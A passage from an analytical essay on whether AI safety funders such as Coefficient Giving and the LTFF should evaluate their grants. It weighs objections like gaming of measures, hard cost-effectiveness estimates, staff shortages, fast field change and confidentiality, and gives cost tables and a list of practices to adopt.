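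Hewlett's Cyber Initiative is a less certain case. Informing Change reports that when Hewlett renewed the initiative in 2017, a year after a consultant's review, staff stopped spreading money across many think tanks and began making larger, longer and more flexible grants to fewer of them. The timing suggests the review helped, but Informing Change doesn't say so. Hewlett then paid for the 2018 study of expert networks to help refine the strategy. The final evaluation began in summer 2022 and came out in October 2023, less than three months before the initiative closed, so it could mainly help other funders.

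Coefficient could still learn from the complaint that Hewlett's large early grants discouraged other donors, and test whether its own grants do the same.

These evaluations clearly shaped one set of grants and may have shaped two other decisions, but nobody has shown that they improved any of the three. Other research doesn't settle the question, because the influence of foundations on policy "remains poorly documented and understudied", according to the Wilson Center. So the difficulty of seeing final outcomes is a poor reason not to evaluate, but an evaluation won't necessarily improve a funder's decisions. It is more likely to help if it finishes before a large decision.

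### Measures get gamed

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders counted meetings with Congress, advocacy groups might schedule hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. Restaurants know what food inspectors will check, but the easiest way to pass is usually still to clean the kitchen.

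The worry is reasonable. Meetings with Congress are easier to fake than a clean kitchen. In both the Gates program and Hewlett's nuclear grants, people with a stake in the result controlled the measure. Teachers' ratings rose in the Gates program without matching gains in their students' results, and Hewlett's grantees reported suspiciously high success.

But gaming is mainly a problem when grantees know the measure in advance and their funding depends on it. An evaluator could ask an advocacy group for a list of last year's meetings, pick 20 at random and call the congressional staff who attended. Coefficient's staff already make predictions about grants, and grantees can't aim for a prediction they haven't seen. However, keeping expectations private leaves grantees guessing, which was Green-Lowe's complaint. A funder could tell them the main goals and keep its detailed predictions private.

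### Cost-effectiveness is too hard to estimate

An LTFF manager suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they prevent. A micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points prevents 100 of them. The manager later gave up on the idea and told Green-Lowe that grantmakers "mostly just have to make best guess qualitative judgements".

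Green-Lowe thinks even a rough estimate is better than none, because it may show that one grant is ten times better than another. But estimates only help if their errors are smaller than the differences between grants. Suppose a funder estimates that one project prevents 100 micro-dooms and another 300, but either figure could be wrong by a factor of 100. The comparison is then almost useless, and the precise numbers may make staff too confident.

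Green-Lowe also argues that if funders can't make such estimates, they should fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which Green-Lowe believes is advocacy. This doesn't follow, because if nobody can estimate what individual projects achieve, it will also be hard to know which category is most effective.

So the funders are probably right not to demand such figures for most grants. But they can evaluate grants without them, as MacArthur's evaluators did. The LTFF, for example, scored projects from −5 to +5 and could have compared those scores with what grantees delivered. If projects that scored 4 did no better than those that barely passed, its managers would have learned that their scores were poor predictors of results.

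### There are too few grantmakers

Limited staff time is the reason funders give most often for evaluating less, and the most persuasive. Coefficient Giving says that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time". In his 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, usually "those millions will just sit in an account for another year".

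Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide were investigating AI safety grants. Green-Lowe proposes hiring more people. Oliver Habryka of the LTFF replied that very few qualified people want to do this full-time, and that part-time candidates take nearly as long to assess but would do much less work. Green-Lowe then suggested that experienced foundation staff could handle budgets and performance targets while part-time advisers supplied the technical knowledge.

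That suggestion suits evaluation better than grantmaking, because the person who checks a past grant doesn't have to be someone who could have found it. Firms like ORS Impact already interview officials and trace policy changes, and a funder could pair them with an AI researcher for a few weeks. As a reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out, other fields use part-time outside reviewers to ease similar shortages, though independent AI experts may be harder to find.

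Muehlhauser says Coefficient already learns from "watching what impact those grants did or didn't have" and from private information about grantees. This surely helps, because staff who have followed a grantee for years will know things an outsider would miss. But they also chose the grantee, and they may never hear again from grantees that failed. Coefficient could test this informal learning by asking staff to assess ten old grants in writing, then comparing their assessments with an outsider's.

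### The field may change before the review is finished

MacArthur hired its evaluators in November 2017. They collected the data for their main report from May 2019 to June 2020. In late 2020, MacArthur decided to leave the field. By then, as MacArthur warned, some of the findings were already out of date.

AI changes faster than arms control does. Coefficient Giving thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within the next few years, and it has set up a team to plan for that. A three-year evaluation started now would be finished in late 2029. If forecasts of a few years are right, the findings might come too late to influence anything important.

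That rules out copying MacArthur's schedule, but Giving What We Can and Nuño Sempere have shown that much faster checks are possible. These checks miss a lot, but they can find projects that produced nothing.

Some lessons also last longer than others. Advice about a particular bill may be useless within months, but a finding that staff are too optimistic about new organizations, or that grants to people without a track record rarely work, should stay useful for as long as the same staff make similar grants. Rapid change can also make a review more urgent, because the assumptions behind last year's grants may no longer hold.

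### What an evaluation has to achieve to pay for itself

Spending 1% of Coefficient's estimated $400 million in 2025 AI safety grants on evaluating them would cost $4 million. If the findings influenced the next year's estimated $1 billion in grants, the evaluations would pay for themselves by making those grants 0.4% more valuable. Coefficient could achieve that by moving $20 million to projects that do 20% more good per dollar.

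This leaves out staff time and delay. A fuller version is:

improvement needed = (evaluators' fees + value lost through delay) ÷ money the findings can still influence

Four million dollars would buy about 14 studies at $275,000 each, twice the median price Hewlett paid a decade ago. If each study took nearly four weeks of grantmakers' time to find files, answer questions and read drafts, all 14 would take about a year of one person's work. By Muehlhauser's figures, that could delay $30 million to $100 million in grants by a year. Coefficient believes money is worth more now than later but gives no rate, so the table uses an assumed loss of 20% of a grant's value for each year of delay.

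| Assumptions | Total cost | Money the findings can influence | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees only | $4M | $1B | 0.4% |
| Findings arrive a year late | $4M | $1B, worth $800M today | 0.5% |
| Half of the money is already committed | $4M | $500M | 0.8% |
| Half is committed, and $30M waits a year | $10M | $500M | 2% |
| Half is committed, and $100M waits a year | $24M | $500M | 4.8% |
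| All grants wait three months for the findings | $54M | $1B | 5.4% |

The delays an evaluation causes can do far more harm than the expense of hiring evaluators. A funder should therefore almost never delay grants for a general review, and it should choose evaluators who need little help from its staff, even if they charge more.

A 2% improvement is plausible but far from guaranteed. It would require Coefficient to move $50 million of the uncommitted $500 million to projects that do 20% more good, and the evaluations of the nuclear and cyber programs don't show that findings usually lead to changes of that size. The improvement could also be zero if staff already know everything the evaluators would tell them.

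Evaluation is more likely to be worthwhile for a few very large renewals. Before approving its recent grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, which total about $138 million, Coefficient could have paid for a $275,000 study of what each organization had done with its earlier grants. If each study took one week of staff time, the two would have had to make the renewals only 0.6% to 1% more valuable to be worthwhile. If each took four weeks, they would have had to make the renewals 1.1% to 2.6% more valuable. The studies would have been worth paying for even if they had only a modest chance of changing the size or terms of the grants.

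### Candor could hurt grantees or help opponents

Hazell writes that "many of the most impressive wins I'm familiar with are fairly sensitive", and advises people considering the job to ask grantmakers for examples in private. An advocacy group may lose its influence if a report reveals which official it persuaded. If a campaign fails, opponents of AI regulation could use an account of the failure against the people who ran it. A small research group could lose its other funders after a bad public review.

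Readers can also misuse an honest report. Despite MacArthur's warning, some people took its nuclear evaluation as evidence that philanthropy can't do much about nuclear weapons.

These are good reasons to keep some results private but not to skip evaluation, since a funder can show the report only to its board and the grantee. It could also share the findings with other funders in confidence, although grantees might then be less open with it.

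Even when a funder has good reason to keep all its best successes confidential, outsiders have to take its word for them, and its failures stay hidden too. A trusted outsider could examine the confidential cases and publish only how many of the claims held up. Coefficient could also write about its own past reasoning without exposing a small grantee. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, a reader asked it to reflect publicly on the OpenAI grant, and one critical report would hardly ruin OpenAI.

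### Which practices to copy

| Conventional practice | Version for an AI safety funder | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Write down expected results before the grant | Add a few predictions with probabilities and dates | Cheap to copy |
| Check what every grantee delivered | One search and one email a year after the grant ends, including for groups that never reapply | Cheap to copy |
| Survey grantees confidentially | Also ask which of the funder's assumptions look wrong | Cheap to copy |
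| Commission outside evaluations | Take two to four months, pair an evaluator with an AI specialist, and finish before a large renewal | Needs adapting |
| Score applications against set criteria | Let staff overrule the score with a written reason, then test whether scores predicted results | Needs adapting |
| Review a whole strategy every five years | Review one group of grants each year | Needs adapting |
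| Stop funding projects that miss early targets | Use only where steady progress is a good sign of later success | Often a poor fit |
| Judge staff by the share of grants that succeed | Judge their forecasts and the total value of their portfolio | A poor fit |

Some evaluation practices need little new staff time. If an assistant spent two hours checking each of the 226 AI safety grants that Coefficient publicly listed for 2025, the work would take 452 hours, or about 11 working weeks. Grantmakers would need to look only at the surprising cases.

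The last two practices could harm a hits-based funder. If staff need most of their grants to succeed, they will choose safe projects over the long shots that such a funder exists to support. Early targets could also lead a funder to drop projects that grow slowly. GiveWell was small for years before it directed large sums to charities, and a funder that enforced early targets might have dropped it.

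A funder that practices hits-based giving should still make some early checks. Within a year or two it can usually tell whether a researcher ran the promised experiments, even if nobody yet knows whether the idea will succeed.
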